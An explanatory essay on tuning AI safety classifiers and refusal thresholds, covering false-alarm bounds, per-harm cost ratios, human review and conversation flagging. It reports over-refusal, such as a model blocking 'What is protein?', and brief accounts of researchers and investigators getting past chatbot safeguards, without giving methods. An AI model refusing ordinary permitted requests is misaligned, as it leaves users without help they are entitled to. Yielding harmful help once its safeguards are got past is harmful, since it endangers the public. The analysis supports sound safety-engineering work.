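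Here a false alarm means interfering with a response that would have been safe anyway. If p is the chance that the model responds safely to a given prompt, then the share of safe responses to that prompt that the filter would change is at most

[v/(1 − v)] × [(1 − p)/p]

For a prompt with p = 0.95, the limit is 1.3% when v = 0.2 and 5.3% when v = 0.5. Averaging over the prompts that lead to safe responses gives the overall limit.

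The proof again uses the likelihood ratio, which is the current odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, divided by the starting odds, (1 − p)/p. It measures how strongly the text so far points to an unsafe ending. Among responses that end safely, the ratio starts at 1 and doesn't rise on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches a level k is at most 1/k. This limit covers the whole response, so it doesn't grow with length, unlike the false-alarm rate of a filter that checks every paragraph independently.

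The guarantee requires the true V, but a real system has only an estimate from a classifier. Einbinder and colleagues therefore calibrate v on a held-out set of safe responses so that the expected rate of unnecessary interventions stays within a chosen limit. In tests with Mistral 7B, the actual rate closely followed the limit, and the method gave a better balance of safety and helpfulness than three other decoding methods, according to a language-model judge.

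The limits in those tests ranged from 5% to 85%, far above those in Anthropic's production systems. Calibrating a limit of 0.1% would take at least 999 safe responses, because the usual correction for sampling error adds 1/(n + 1) to the observed rate, where n is the number of safe responses. The calibration responses also have to resemble real traffic, or the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Different thresholds for different harms

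β depends on how bad a miss is, so a single threshold is rarely best for every category. If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms for copyright and 10,000 for biological weapons, the best c in the first table is 1.53 for copyright and −0.77 for biological weapons, given the same d' and the same share of harmful requests.

Anthropic took this approach to an extreme when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered a block soon after the launch.

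A blocked user still gets an answer from a less capable model, so a false alarm is less serious. If this fallback is a tenth as bad for a benign user as a refusal, β falls by a factor of ten and the best c falls by 0.77 at d' = 3. However, the benefit depends on the weaker model giving little help with harmful requests, since those go to it too.

In August 2026, a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic says the classifier became better at distinguishing benign queries from dual-use ones and still generally triggers on harmful ones, which suggests an increase in d'. But as with Fable 5.2, Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a hit rate, so part of the reduction may come from a higher threshold. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback.

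Policy changes can also reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities. Such a change moves requests from the harmful set to the benign set, so the old and new values of d' aren't comparable.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

With human reviewers, the system needs two thresholds. It answers requests that are very unlikely to be harmful, refuses those that are very likely to be, and sends the rest to a person. If a review costs C_R and reviewers are always right, review is the cheapest option when

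C_R/C_M < p < 1 − C_R/C_FA

Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss 100 and a review 0.5. Requests with a 0.5% to 50% chance of being harmful should then go to a reviewer. With d' = 3 and one harmful request in 1,000, about 2% of all requests fall in this range, and reviewing them reduces the total loss by about a fifth compared with the best single threshold. Mistakes by reviewers would make the reduction smaller.

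The benefit also depends on whether the system is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. Hu tested this by sending the least confident half of each model's decisions to review. For Gemma 2 9B, the error rate fell from 17% to 8% on the remaining half, but OLMo's was still 25% because it was confident about many of its mistakes. Half of Hu's test set is harmful, so these rates don't apply to ordinary traffic.

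A chat user expects a reply within seconds, so people usually can't review a request before the model responds. Automatic escalation is faster. In the final system by Cunningham and colleagues, a detector that uses the model's activations and takes little compute passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the first detector because they only add computation.

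Another option is to review conversations after the model has responded. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation and flags some for investigation, without blocking anything. On Fable 5, the system identifies 94% of high-priority conversations, with a reported false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-priority, more than 90% of the flags would be wrong. That may be acceptable, since a wrong flag takes up an investigator's time but doesn't deprive the user of an answer. It can also reduce the user's privacy, because Anthropic may retain flagged conversations.

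### Who sets the price of a miss?

A model's refusal threshold implies a cost ratio, even if the developer never states one. The ratio follows from the base rate of harmful requests and β, which is e^(d'c) by the formula for c. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the threshold of model A from the first section is right if a miss is about 590 times as bad as a false alarm, and model B's is right if a miss is about 2,200 times as bad.

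People disagree about how harmful a miss is, partly because it matters less if the user could easily get the same help elsewhere. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and described the work as routine defence. It nevertheless trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more benign coding requests. The government lifted the controls after 18 days. The controls had made this kind of miss very damaging for Anthropic, regardless of how much it harmed the public.

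The same argument arose in November. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that investigators at the US Government Accountability Office got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to provide information that could help plan attacks, each within 12 hours of testing. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the investigation, called for stronger safeguards. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots gave any advantage over an internet search, an issue the investigators said was outside their scope.

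The harm from false alarms is also hard to estimate. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argues that restrictive models slow down security teams during an attack, while the attackers don't face the same limits. For such a team, a false alarm could do as much harm as some misses. Fortune (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the company's safeguards for Fable 5 "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

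Testing a model only on harmful requests can reveal reasons to lower the threshold, so that the model refuses more readily, but not reasons to raise it. Complaints from blocked users have the opposite bias, because they come only from people whose requests were refused.

Developers could reasonably decide how much weight to give a miss relative to a false alarm, since they can measure both error rates and change a threshold within days. But many of the people a miss could hurt aren't customers, so a developer that considered only its revenue would give misses too little weight. Governments can represent those people, though they may overreact to a single alarming report because blocked users are less visible. Anthropic wants regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, which would also stop companies from competing by refusing less.

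Access programmes reduce the need for a single weighting of misses against wrongful refusals. If verification makes harmful requests ten times rarer among approved biologists, β rises tenfold and the best c rises by 0.77 at d' = 3, even if everyone agrees on how bad a miss is. But people without credentials, including students and amateurs, still face the stricter threshold.

Better discrimination also makes it less important to agree on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and d' = 3, someone who considers a miss as bad as 100 false alarms would choose a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, and someone who considers it as bad as 1,000 would choose 6.7%. With d' = 5, they would choose 0.15% and 0.62%, and either threshold would catch at least 97% of harmful requests.
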